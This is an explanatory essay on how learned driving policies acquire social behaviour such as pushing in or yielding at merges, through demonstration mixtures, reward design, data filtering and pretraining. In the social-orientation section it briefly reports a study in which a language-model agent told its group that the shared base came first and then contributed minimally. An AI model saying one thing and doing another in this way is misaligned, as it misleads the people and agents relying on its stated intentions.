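# Unintended social behaviour in learned policies: how it comes from training data, and why it is hard to certify and hold accountable

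## What is the social orientation of a learned policy?

The social orientation of a policy is how much weight its behaviour gives, in effect, to the interests of others against its own task. Suppose two cars reach a highway merge at the same moment, one on the ramp and the other in the right-hand lane, and only one can go first. If a person is driving the ramp car, what it does depends on that person's manners. If a computer is driving, it depends on a policy, which is a function that turns what the car observes (its own speed, the size of the gap, how fast the other car is closing) into what the car does. Engineers used to write such functions as rules, but now they often train them on data. A trained policy has some habit at merges, whether or not anyone on the project considered how it should treat other drivers. It may push in, or it may hang back until the ramp runs out.

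### How a driving policy learns

Most training starts from demonstration data, which are recordings of people or other driving systems acting in the kinds of situation the policy will encounter. Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use them. A training program gives the model each recorded situation, compares the model's predicted steering and braking with what the demonstrator did, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If the recorded drivers usually opened a gap for merging cars, predicting that behaviour reduces the difference, so the policy learns to open gaps even though nothing in the procedure refers to courtesy.

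Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula written by the designers turns the result of each step into a number, the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024), a study of highway merging, gives the standard goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards count for less. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy interact with each other in simulation, so both cars at the merge run the same policy and no human driver influences how they behave.

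In end-to-end driving, as *DriveZero* (2026) defines it, one learned system turns sensor readings and a route directly into the car's motion. Older self-driving cars used separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, so an engineer who disliked how a car merged could change a rule in the planning module. An end-to-end car has no separate merging rule to change. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the usual training recipe as behavioural cloning on recordings from a large fleet, followed by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations that the recordings barely cover. Imitation is still the dominant method, according to *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), though *DriveZero* learns from the simulated runs of a reinforcement-learning policy instead of human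 trajectories.

These systems are on the road in large numbers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised system that has been end-to-end since 2024, had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that this total includes owners who made a single upfront payment. In China, 21.0% of the passenger cars sold from January to September 2026 came with city driving assistance, either as standard or as a pre-installed option, according to figures from the carmakers' association reported in 新浪汽车's *1—9月城市NOA渗透率突破20% 华为乾崑搭载量达到51.53万辆* (2026). The same article dates the industry's turn to end-to-end models to 2024, but the 21.0% figure does not specifically count end-to-end cars.

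### Social value orientation

Psychologists had a number for social orientation in people long before anyone needed one for cars. Social value orientation, or SVO, expresses it as an angle θ:

U = cos(θ) × own payoff + sin(θ) × other's payoff

U is the quantity the person acts as if maximising. At 0 degrees, only the person's own payoff counts. At 45 degrees, both payoffs count equally, and at 90 degrees, only the other person's counts. Below 0 degrees, the other person's loss counts as a gain.

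Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, built the questionnaire behind the usual labels. Each of its six questions offers a sliding scale of ways to split points between oneself and another person. To get the angle, a researcher averages the points kept and the points given separately, subtracts 50 from each average, and takes the inverse tangent of the given result divided by the kept result. Four bands cover the range of angles. The right-hand column below converts each angle into an exchange rate, tan(θ), the value of one unit of the other person's payoff in units of one's own.

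| Band | Angle | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | below −12.04° | below −0.21 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 1.55 |
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | above 1.55 |

The cut-offs look odd because they come from the questionnaire. On its six questions, a consistent individualist scores at most 7.82 degrees, and someone who always maximises the joint total scores at least 37.09. Murphy and colleagues put the boundary between individualistic and prosocial halfway between those two scores. In their sample of 56 people, about 59% scored as prosocial and 35% as individualistic, averaged over three ways of measuring. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) applies the same bands to language-model agents, using the average payoff of all the other players as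 the payoff to "the other".

Now back to the merge, with some made-up payoffs. Say that going first is worth 10 to the ramp car and 4 to the car in the lane, which has to brake. Yielding is worth 7 to the ramp car and 9 to the other. Then:

- going first gives U = 10 cos(θ) + 4 sin(θ)
- yielding gives U = 7 cos(θ) + 9 sin(θ)

Yielding scores higher than going first when 5 sin(θ) is larger than 3 cos(θ), which happens when tan(θ) is above 0.6, or θ is above about 31 degrees. That threshold is well inside the prosocial band, so two policies can both be labelled "prosocial" and make opposite choices in the same situation. A policy at 25 degrees goes first (10.75 against 10.15 for yielding), while a policy at 40 degrees yields (11.15 against 10.23 for going first).

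Scoring the questionnaire more precisely would not distinguish these two policies. An agent that follows the formula exactly always chooses one end of each scale, and these two choose the same end on all six questions, so both score 37.09 degrees. None of the questions poses a trade-off that the two policies would resolve differently, as the merge does.

The flip point also moves with the payoffs. If traffic is light and the ramp car loses almost nothing by waiting, so that yielding is worth 9 to it instead of 7, the flip point drops to about 11 degrees and even an individualistic policy at 15 degrees yields. One polite merge is therefore weak evidence about the angle, and estimating it from behaviour takes many encounters with different payoffs.

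The angle assigned to a given piece of driving also depends on how the payoffs are defined. In Poots's simulated merges, the merging car's own payoff is mostly its speed, while the payoff to the cars around it depends on the gaps they are left with, minus a penalty if the merging car is slower than the car behind it. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a paper on generating traffic scenarios, argues that a driver can realistically consider only another driver's safety and comfort, because nobody can see where the other car is trying to go.

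### Behaviour, not motives

An angle describes how a policy behaves, and words like "pushy" and "courteous" are shorthand for that behaviour. A policy that yields like a 40-degree driver need not contain any quantity that represents the other driver's interests. If it learned by behavioural cloning, it may yield simply because the people in the recordings yielded.

Even as a description, the angle is incomplete, because it records the ratio of the two weights but not their size. *SocialDriveGen* argues that a single SVO value therefore fails to distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about himself and little about others, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. Both may cut in front of another car, but the selfish driver would be more likely to hold back if doing so put him in danger.

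Language-model agents produce talk as well as actions, and the two can conflict. Slumbers and colleagues had five agents, all running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, play a game in which settlers on Mars must either maintain a shared base or collect points for themselves. Each agent's prompt included an SVO angle. In one round, when the agent at −15 degrees was the leader, it told the group that the base's health came first, then contributed a minimal amount to the base. Social orientation, as the term applies here, depends on actions, so the agent's small contribution would keep it out of the prosocial band despite its prosocial message.

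An angle measured in one setting also does not reliably predict behaviour in another. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people fill in the questionnaire and then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24, which is a real but weak relationship. There is no obvious reason to expect a stronger one between how considerate a policy is at merges and how considerate it is towards pedestrians.

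### Safety, legality and competence

Social orientation is easy to mistake for other properties of a driving policy, and safety is the closest of these. Poots criticises several earlier merging policies because their training rewards covered only the merging car's own goals and ignored how even a successful merge affects surrounding traffic. Such a policy can be safe, at least by collision count, but inconsiderate if it makes the car behind brake hard at every merge. The two properties do overlap. Poots lists avoiding near misses among the benefits of courtesy, and a safety engineer would count it as a safety benefit.

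A policy's social orientation is separate from whether it obeys the law. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a long review of the field, gives the example of a car that lawfully but unhelpfully waits out the full three seconds at a stop sign while the drivers around it wonder why it isn't moving. It also describes an experienced driver who crosses a solid white line to get around a car waiting to turn left, a small offence that keeps traffic flowing, though Wang and colleagues add that they do not want autonomous cars to break the rules. For lane changes in heavy traffic, they observe, the rules forbid a collision but do not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to make a gap. The same is true of the merge, so the 25-degree and 40-degree policies can both be legal.

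Poor planning can also look like rudeness. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system handles the space immediately around the car well but plans less well over longer distances, and that it sometimes prepares late for a turn that requires several lane changes. If it then crosses two lanes at the last moment, it seems rude to the driver it cuts in front of. A policy with the same social orientation but better foresight would have moved over half a mile earlier. Anyone who judges a policy's social orientation from a single clip of a car cutting in is liable to mistake poor planning for rudeness.

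### Where a trait comes from

If a policy really is consistently pushy, a designer may have specified that trait, the reward may have produced it, or the policy may have learned it from the training data.

A trait is specified when somebody states it. Poots writes the SVO angle into the reward, so that a setting of 45 degrees gives equal weight to the merging car and its neighbours. He trains separate policies at a range of angles from individualistic to altruistic. The angle is then a design parameter that people can inspect and dispute. But stating a trait does not guarantee that the agent will have it. In the Mars game, the settlement survived in 81% of runs, well above the rate in recent studies with human players. One possible explanation, according to Slumbers and colleagues, is that the model has a prosocial tendency that the assigned angles cannot fully override. Their other explanation,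 perhaps just as likely, is that the agents held a planning meeting every round, and groups that talk more do better.

A reward-made trait follows from what the reward favours, although nobody specified the trait. The merging policies that Poots criticises are examples. Their designers rewarded things like progress and a successful merge, and the policies ended up with an effective angle near zero. Commercial practice may include a subtler case. Nebot and Berrio Perez list a reduced need for human intervention among the usual rewards in the second phase of training. The person who intervenes is the one in the car. If that person minds being stuck on a ramp more than cutting someone off, the reward will favour cutting in, and it won't reflect any objection from the driver who had to brake. Still, a reward is a short formula, so a careful reader could in principle predict such effects.

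A trait learned from data has no such formula to read. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, imitation gives a policy the merging and yielding conventions of the people it copies, along with what they call "human-style biases". The result depends on which people were recorded, on which roads, and which recordings an engineer discarded as bad driving. Adding a reward does not remove the effect of the data. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) finds that driving policies trained by reinforcement learning on fixed datasets developed different "personalities" depending on the mix of data. Datasets with more random behaviour tended to produce policies that pressed ahead, while monotonous data from a single driving model produced cautious ones.

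The paper's tentative explanation is that random data contains many absurd actions, such as swerving on a straight road, which make driving straight on look very good by comparison. The paper's scale runs from safety to efficiency, so it measures something related to social orientation rather than social orientation itself. But the same mechanism can make a car bold or timid without anyone intending it. We call such a trait a data artefact: nobody specified it, and it comes from how engineers collected, mixed or filtered the data.

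## How does the makeup of a dataset become social behaviour?

Behavioural cloning turns recordings into manners by averaging. Take one recurring situation, in which a car tries to squeeze in from a side street and the policy can either yield or keep going. Suppose that the recorded drivers yielded in a fraction p of the clips that show this situation, and that the policy yields with probability q. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood: for each clip, minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the driver actually did. A choice to which the policy gave a low probability therefore adds a lot to the loss. The average over all the clips is

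L(q) = −p log(q) − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at q = p, where the policy yields exactly as often as the recorded drivers did.

But p is itself an average. If several groups of drivers supplied the clips, and group k supplied a share w_k of them and yields at a rate p_k, then

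p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The same result holds for any number of possible actions. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the learned probability of each action approaches the average of the demonstrators' probabilities for that action, weighted by how often each demonstrator appears in that situation.

The shares are based on clips of the situation, not hours of driving, so an engineer who knows only the hours can't work out the weights. If a city supplies 35% of the hours in a dataset, but cars squeeze in from side streets twice as often there as elsewhere, it supplies 70 of these clips for every 65 from the other cities, or 52% of the total.

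### Two cities that look alike

Suppose that drivers in city A yield 80% of the time and drivers in city B only 30%, and that nothing the cameras record distinguishes a street in A from one in B. If w is A's share of the clips, the learned yield rate is

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

Suppose A's share falls from 45% to 35%, perhaps because a few test cars moved to B for the winter. The effect depends on how the policy chooses an action. It can sample, choosing at random according to the learned probabilities, or it can always take the most likely action. A third kind of policy has no probabilities. It is trained to minimise the squared error of a single output, such as speed, so it learns to output the mean. For this third kind, suppose that drivers who yield slow to 20 km/h and the others stay at 60 km/h.

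| City A's share | Policy that samples | Policy that takes the likeliest action | Policy trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | yields 52.5% of the time | always yields | drives at 39 km/h |
| 35% | yields 47.5% of the time | never yields | drives at 41 km/h |

The sampling policy barely changes. The likeliest-action policy switches from always courteous to never courteous, because A's share has crossed 40%, where the learned rate is one half. The policy trained on squared error drives at a speed that no driver in either city chose, which is too fast to open a proper gap but too slow to get out of the way.

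A simulation study found something close to the last two columns. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger trained a policy on a software driver that aimed only for one of four speeds (0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h). The policy's own speeds covered the whole range in between, and it slowed down at green lights, where the light might be about to change. (Its loss was the absolute error, whose exact optimum is the median and not the mean, so the blending came from the network as well as from the formula.) They then built a version that predicts a probability for each of the four speeds. In a test full of staged hazards, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre when it drove at the likeliest speed and 0.83 times when it drove at the probability-weighted average. Averaging made this policy more cautious, so a seemingly technical choice changed how it treated other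 road users.

Some recent planners add a selection step. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples 16 candidate trajectories and drives the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. Even if the learned yield rate were only 5%, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 would yield, assuming independent samples. At a yield rate of 47.5%, the 16 would almost always include both yielding and not yielding. The policy's social behaviour then depends more on the designers' scoring rule than on the mixture of training data.

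### Who, where and when

Real mixtures can be very lopsided. NAVSIM, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, uses recordings from four cities, with 73.9% of its training scenes from Las Vegas, 10.8% from Boston, 9.2% from Pittsburgh and 6.1% from Singapore (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, *Don't Test Where You Trained*, 2026). Drivers in these cities have different habits. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the recordings, mentions Boston drivers who love to double park and a custom order of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh, where oncoming drivers often let the first left-turning car go as the light changes.

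Suppose every driver in Pittsburgh followed this custom and nobody elsewhere did. If left turns were spread evenly over the data, a policy that could not tell the cities apart would follow the custom 9.2% of the time if it sampled its actions, and never if it always took the most likely one. Pittsburgh drivers would find it rude, although it would be doing what most of its demonstrators did.

But if a policy can tell the cities apart, it can learn a separate rate for each, and w stops mattering. Poh and colleagues have good evidence that policies recognise particular places. In NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each planner twice, once on the original data and once on a version that kept training and test areas apart, then compared the two on scenes that neither had trained on. The three camera-based planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points out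 of 100 higher when trained on the original data, and nearly all of that advantage came from places that a training drive had passed in the same direction. For one planner, the advantage was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere.

So a policy may well learn local driving customs on the streets it has memorised and fall back on the general mix of behaviour in its training data everywhere else. This is an inference, because in unfamiliar places the planners mostly got worse at staying on the road and keeping clear of other objects, and the benchmark does not score yielding. The same limit applies to another test by Poh and colleagues, in which removing Pittsburgh from the training data lowered two planners' scores by about 11 points there and by less than one point in the other cities. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) fits separate models of traffic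 behaviour to each city and still scores over 97% in Las Vegas against 92% in Pittsburgh, but differences between the cities' roads could explain that gap as easily as differences between their drivers.

The time of day when driving is recorded should matter for the same reason the city does. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists traffic density among the factors that shape how drivers interact, and density changes over the day. A policy trained mostly on rush-hour recordings would learn to accept small gaps, which would look pushy at ten in the evening. This too is an inference from the mechanism, not an experimental result.

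The demonstrator can also have better information than the policy that copies it. In simulators, the demonstrator is usually a program that knows the exact speed and position of every car, so it can pass very close to others without hitting them. A policy that learns to pass that closely from camera images does not know those speeds and positions as precisely. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed the demonstrator so that it ignored whatever the policy's cameras could not see, braked near visible hazards, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars when turning. The amount of data and the places stayed the same. The policy's score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, while the demonstrator's own score did not change. The score measures safety, since it counts collisions and other infractions, but passing too close is also rude to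 other drivers.

A policy can also learn to drive timidly when it sees less than the human drivers it copies. *IGDrivSim* (2024) trained policies with a narrower view than those drivers had. One policy braked hard when something entered its field of view, whereas the humans had anticipated it and slowed smoothly.

Some differences in driving style have causes other than the recordings. Zheng and colleagues compared six published planners on the same NAVSIM scenes, using a score for harsh acceleration, braking and jerk on which the human drivers are at zero. The planners ranged from −0.01 to 2.70. Their differences in training method and architecture probably explain more of that spread than the recorded drivers do.

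### Filtering

Developers rarely train on everything they record. Elon Musk has said that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training Tesla's system, according to the car-news site Teslarati. Selection on that scale can overwhelm the original mixture, and the arithmetic is simple. If a filter keeps a fraction k_y of the clips with yielding and k_n of the clips without, then

odds of yielding after filtering = odds before × (k_y / k_n)

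In the two-city example, the likeliest-action policy never yields when A's share is 35%. If human graders keep 60% of the clips in which the driver yields and 50% of the others, the yield rate in the remaining clips rises to 52%, and the policy always yields. A mild preference among the graders, which they may not be aware of, is enough to cause this change.

Tesla has used graders like these. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which the engineer Dhaval Shroff explains that the company trained only on clips where people "handled a situation well". Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The standard is sensible, but because passengers give Uber drivers their stars, it favours the person in the car, as a reward for fewer interventions does.

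Removing "bad" drivers from a dataset requires a definition of bad driving, which introduces its own bias. *StyleDrive* (2025), a dataset of real driving with style labels, labels a clip aggressive if either a set of rules or a vision-language model classifies it that way, but conservative only if both do. Deleting the aggressive clips would also delete many borderline ones, and the policy would become more timid. Zheng and colleagues add that when a car is almost stationary, such labels depend more on the scene than on the driver. Deleting clips by label could therefore remove whole kinds of traffic.

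Filtering by outcome has less obvious effects. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) give an example with a risky action and a safe one. The risky action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the safe action gives 6 or 4, so the safe action is better on average, by 5 to 0. Both actions appear equally often in the data. A method that selects the action with the best recorded result picks the risky one, because 10 is the highest reward in the data. In traffic, the reward of 10 corresponds to the times when the other driver gave way. Villaflor and colleagues argue that such methods in effect assume the rest of the world will cooperate, and they confirmed the bias in a toy driving task.

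The same four outcomes can be used to work out what happens when an engineer deletes the crashes, meaning the cases that paid −10:

- A policy trained by behavioural cloning becomes more cautious. One of the three remaining outcomes belongs to the risky action, so its share falls from a half to a third.
- A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same cleaned data becomes pushier. The risky action now appears to pay 10 every time, against an average of 5 for the safe one.
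- If the engineer is stricter and keeps only the best quarter of the outcomes, even the cloned policy takes the risky action every time.

Drivers sometimes brake hard to yield to someone who appears late, so deleting hard braking leaves a policy with fewer examples of giving way at the last moment. A filter can also remove decisions by accident. To keep the statistics clean, Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, dropped quarter-second windows in which the car was not clearly going left, right or straight. Kieto acknowledges that this excluded some of the moments when a car begins a turn.

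A newer approach selects clips by their measured effect on the finished policy. In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each demonstration would raise a given planner's score. The same pool of demonstrations was ranked very differently for different planners. For one planner, adding the best quarter of a synthetic pool to the real data raised the score from 84.8 to 88.3, while adding the entire pool raised it only to 85.5. Because the method works, it matters how the score is defined. The score covers safety, traffic rules, comfort and the car's own progress, but not how much the car inconveniences other drivers. A clip in which the driver waits to let someone in loses points for progress and, unless waiting avoided a danger, gains none. Selection by this score should therefore reduce the share of courteous driving in the training data, though Xu and colleagues did not test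 for that.

### Rebalancing towards rare events

An engineer can give rare clips more weight instead of removing common ones. Tesla had to do something similar for stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of Autopilot software, said during a demonstration drive in August 2023 that only 0.5% of people actually stop at them. A policy that copied these drivers faithfully would roll through. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. The car still rolled over the line at one stop sign during that drive.

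Full stops are so rare that the correction has to be huge. The odds of one are 1 to 199, so an engineer would have to count each full stop more than 199 times to make it the most likely action, and about 1,800 times to make a policy that samples its actions stop fully nine times out of ten. Everything else in those clips gets the same weight. If people who stop fully also tend to pause longer and wait for bigger gaps, the policy will learn those habits too, and a correction meant to make it follow the law will also make it more hesitant.

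Giving dangerous events extra weight in training has a similar side effect. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb steps out in 1 of 100 scenes that look alike, and an engineer counts that scene 20 times so that the policy learns to brake for it. It then makes up 20 of 119 scenes, and a sampling policy brakes 17% of the time in front of people who are standing still. Pedestrians may find this considerate, but the driver behind probably won't. Some developers will accept this for the sake of safety, but it is a trade-off between groups of road users and is seldom described that way.

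### Shortcuts

Besides copying the wrong proportions, a policy can respond to the wrong features of the scene. Suppose that the recorded drivers stopped for pedestrians, and that in nearly all of those clips the car in front was braking too. A policy that reacts to brake lights would then have almost as low a loss as one that reacts to pedestrians. It would stop for pedestrians in a queue of braking cars but fail to stop for them on an empty road. In this error, called causal confusion, the policy relies on something that merely accompanies the real reason for an action.

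The best-documented case involves the car's own speed. A car's recent motion predicts its next motion very well, so a planner can do well by simply continuing it. Tang, Feng and colleagues call this driving "by inertia" in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*. They say that the large share of straight driving in the usual datasets makes it worse, but they mainly blame the common design in which the car's speed enters the network early and lets the planner bypass the scene. Poh and colleagues' results give an idea of how well inertia works. A baseline that received only the car's own motion, with no camera input, scored 64.9 on NAVSIM, against 80.7 for the weakest planner that used sensor data about the scene. A policy that relies on inertia would hold its speed when another car needs room, and other drivers would take that for stubbornness.

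Policies can also learn a shortcut that looks like barging in. Many simulator policies receive their route as a series of target points, and the demonstrator always drives through them, so steering straight at the next point is usually right. Jaeger and colleagues showed that policies learn to do this and may cut a corner into the opposing lane when the point is far away. Nguyen and colleagues found that if the point lies in the next lane, the policy steers aggressively towards it and ignores the traffic there. Using a better demonstrator did not eliminate the problem, but changing how the policy receives its route reduced it.

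### Few examples of negotiation

Most driving involves no negotiation, and a dataset may contain little of it even when its creator tries to balance the manoeuvres. Kieto programmed a simulator to record equal numbers of left turns, right turns and straight crossings. But each recording lasted 30 seconds and a turn took only a few seconds, so 89% of the training windows showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking. By the end of training, the error on left turns was about 2.6 times the error on straight driving.

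Small errors also compound once the policy drives by itself. Each one takes the car slightly further from the situations in the recordings, which makes the next error more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, and Kieto's policy makes 1,200 of them a minute. In a negotiation, the other driver reacts to every hesitation, which can take the car even further from the recorded situations.

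The loss covers only situations that appear in the clips. In other situations, the policy extends what it learned from similar ones. If the most similar clips show mostly steady driving, it will tend to keep going, and if they show stopped cars, it may freeze. Kieto reports that in his early experiments, with about seven minutes of driving, failures clustered where data was sparse. The final policy drove for hours without a collision, but it was alone on the road, so this did not test its behaviour toward other road users.

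### Habits from text and images

Some driving policies now start from a vision-language model, which has already been trained on an enormous collection of text and images. Zheng and colleagues built theirs on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned its language component on human driving and left the image-processing component unchanged. The developer of such a policy chooses the driving clips but not the original text and images, which somebody else chose years earlier for other purposes.

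A simplified formula shows when the older material matters. Say that the pretrained model would yield at a rate q, and that this tendency is as hard to shift as m clips' worth of evidence. After training on n clips in which drivers yield at a rate p, the policy yields at roughly

(np + mq) / (n + m)

If the pretrained rate q is 90%, the rate in the demonstration clips p is 50%, and pretraining carries as much weight as m = 50 clips, then training on a thousand clips brings the rate down to 52%, but training on ten leaves it at 83%. Real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but pretrained tendencies should still persist most where demonstrations are scarce, as in negotiation.

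The evidence that language models have such tendencies comes from outside driving. Mishra (2025), in *value laden are llms developing their own moral code*, describes a study that found models had stable preferences about whose lives matter more. Some valued Japanese or African lives above American ones, although American companies had trained them mostly on English text. These preferences were more consistent in larger models. There is similar evidence from the Mars game, where the agents may have been more cooperative than their assigned angles specified. Neither result shows that a car built on such a model would yield more, or yield more to some people than to others.

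### Why more data does not average it away

Many engineers would call these quirks of small datasets, and more data does largely improve competence. Woven by Toyota, which deployed a learned planner on the streets of San Francisco, wrote in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*: "More data leads to better performance." In Isaacson's account, Tesla's network worked poorly with fewer than a million clips and became really good after a million and a half. More data also helps with thin coverage, and with shortcuts if it includes cases in which the misleading feature and the real one don't occur together.

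A mixture is different, because more data from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. In the two-city example with A's share at 35%, the true yield rate is 47.5%. With 100 clips, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the recorded rate exceeds 50% by chance roughly three times in ten, and the likeliest-action policy then yields. With 10,000 clips, the standard deviation is only half a point, so it is almost certain that the policy will never yield.

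Adding data from new sources only replaces one mixture with another. Even a recording of every car on earth would weight drivers by how much they drive, so a taxi driver would count many times more than someone who drives only on Sundays. Elluswamy has argued that robots trained on human data pick up values "aligned with what humans value" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). In its filing for European approval, *Article 39*, Tesla describes safe distances and predictability as "natural emergent properties" of imitating high-quality human driving. Both statements leave out how the data is weighted, even though people value different things at a merge and somebody decided which driving was high quality.

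Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, rejects the idea that behavioural data improves with volume and proposes learning only from the people who are most competent or morally mature at a task. This would replace an accidental weighting of people's behaviour with a deliberate one, and a developer who followed the advice would have to say whose driving counts as mature.

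## What happens in experiments when the training data changes?

Training the same policy with and without recorded driving shows directly what the recordings contribute to its social behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, made this comparison in simulation, using between ten minutes and thirty hours of recorded driving. They call their method spiced self-play because it adds a small amount of recorded driving to a huge amount of simulated experience.

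### Thirty minutes of recorded driving

The method first uses behavioural cloning to train a policy, called the anchor, on clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short traffic scenes from six American cities. The anchor then stays fixed while a new policy, starting from random behaviour, learns by self-play, controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. The new policy receives a reward of +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for speed, following distance or giving way.

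The anchor influences the second stage through one extra term in the loss:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 0.075 × D(anchor, policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. It is the average over actions of log(anchor's probability / policy's probability), weighted by the anchor's probabilities. If the anchor yields 80% of the time in some situation, D is 0 for a policy that also yields 80% of the time, 0.83 for one that yields 20% of the time, and 3.2 for one that yields only 1% of the time. The penalty is mild for a policy that is somewhat pushier than the recorded drivers and severe for one that almost never does what they usually did. It applies in the situations that the policy gets into, which may be very different from the recorded ones. Because the anchor is a clone, the penalty also reflects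 whatever mixture of habits the recordings contain.

Each policy trained for 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, completing 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. The policy drove one car, and all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

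| Driving data behind the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no anchor) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. Measured by the reward, the policies with and without this anchor are about equally good. Ten minutes of data was too little, and the resulting policy had more collisions overall than the one with no anchor. Increasing the data from thirty minutes to thirty hours brought only small gains.

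The collisions were also milder with an anchor. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% (roughly 50 of 213) without an anchor to 2.0% (roughly 1 of 62) with one. The drop is large, but the 2.0% is not a precise estimate because it is based on so few severe collisions.

The change in manners is the most important result here, but the evidence for it is weaker. Cornelisse and colleagues watched videos of both kinds of policy and judged that the anchored cars kept more distance, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. They call this analysis qualitative and give no counts of yields or cut-ins. They did measure pace, and the unanchored policy finished in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, compared with 64 for the anchored one. The unanchored policy was also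 an average of 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded car's position along the route, and the anchor reduced this to 5.6 metres. The slower pace fits with more courteous driving, because a car that forced its way through every gap would be unlikely to go slowly, but it isn't a direct measure of courtesy.

The anchor trained on thirty minutes of data arrived cleanly in only 37% of the test scenes, against 97% for the policy it guided. SMART, a more sophisticated imitation model, caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes when trained on thirty minutes of data and in 1.6% when trained on the entire dataset. So it seems that the skill came mostly from self-play, and that the recordings mostly influenced which of many workable driving styles the policy settled on. So little data was enough because the reward leaves most of driving style open, and the penalty can settle the style without having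 to teach the policy how to drive.

Reading the collision figures as a measure of consideration has two problems. First, replayed road users can't react, so a replayed driver will hit a car that cuts in where a real one might brake. Second, the people in the recordings were reacting to the recorded car, so a policy that stays close to that car's path and pace will have fewer collisions simply because it is roughly where they left room for the car. Even so, in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, anchored policies caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether any of this transfers to real roads.

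The experiment varied only the amount of data. Nobody trained one anchor on pushy drivers and another on patient ones and compared the results. The experiment shows that recordings can change a policy's social behaviour, but not that this behaviour follows the mix of driving styles in the data as the mathematics of behavioural cloning predicts.

### Haste without any human data

The unanchored policy had never copied a recorded manoeuvre, so it can't have learned to push from a demonstrator. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the pushing to the reward. The discount on later rewards multiplied the value of arriving by 0.99 for each step of delay, so arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps only 0.53. They point out that people want to get there on time but don't usually try to get there as fast as possible.

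Discounting also puts a price on risk. Suppose that a car can arrive ten steps (one second) sooner by squeezing through a gap, with a probability p of a crash that costs 1 and ends the trip at the moment when it would have arrived. If waiting is perfectly safe, squeezing through is the better choice when

(1 − p) − p > 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

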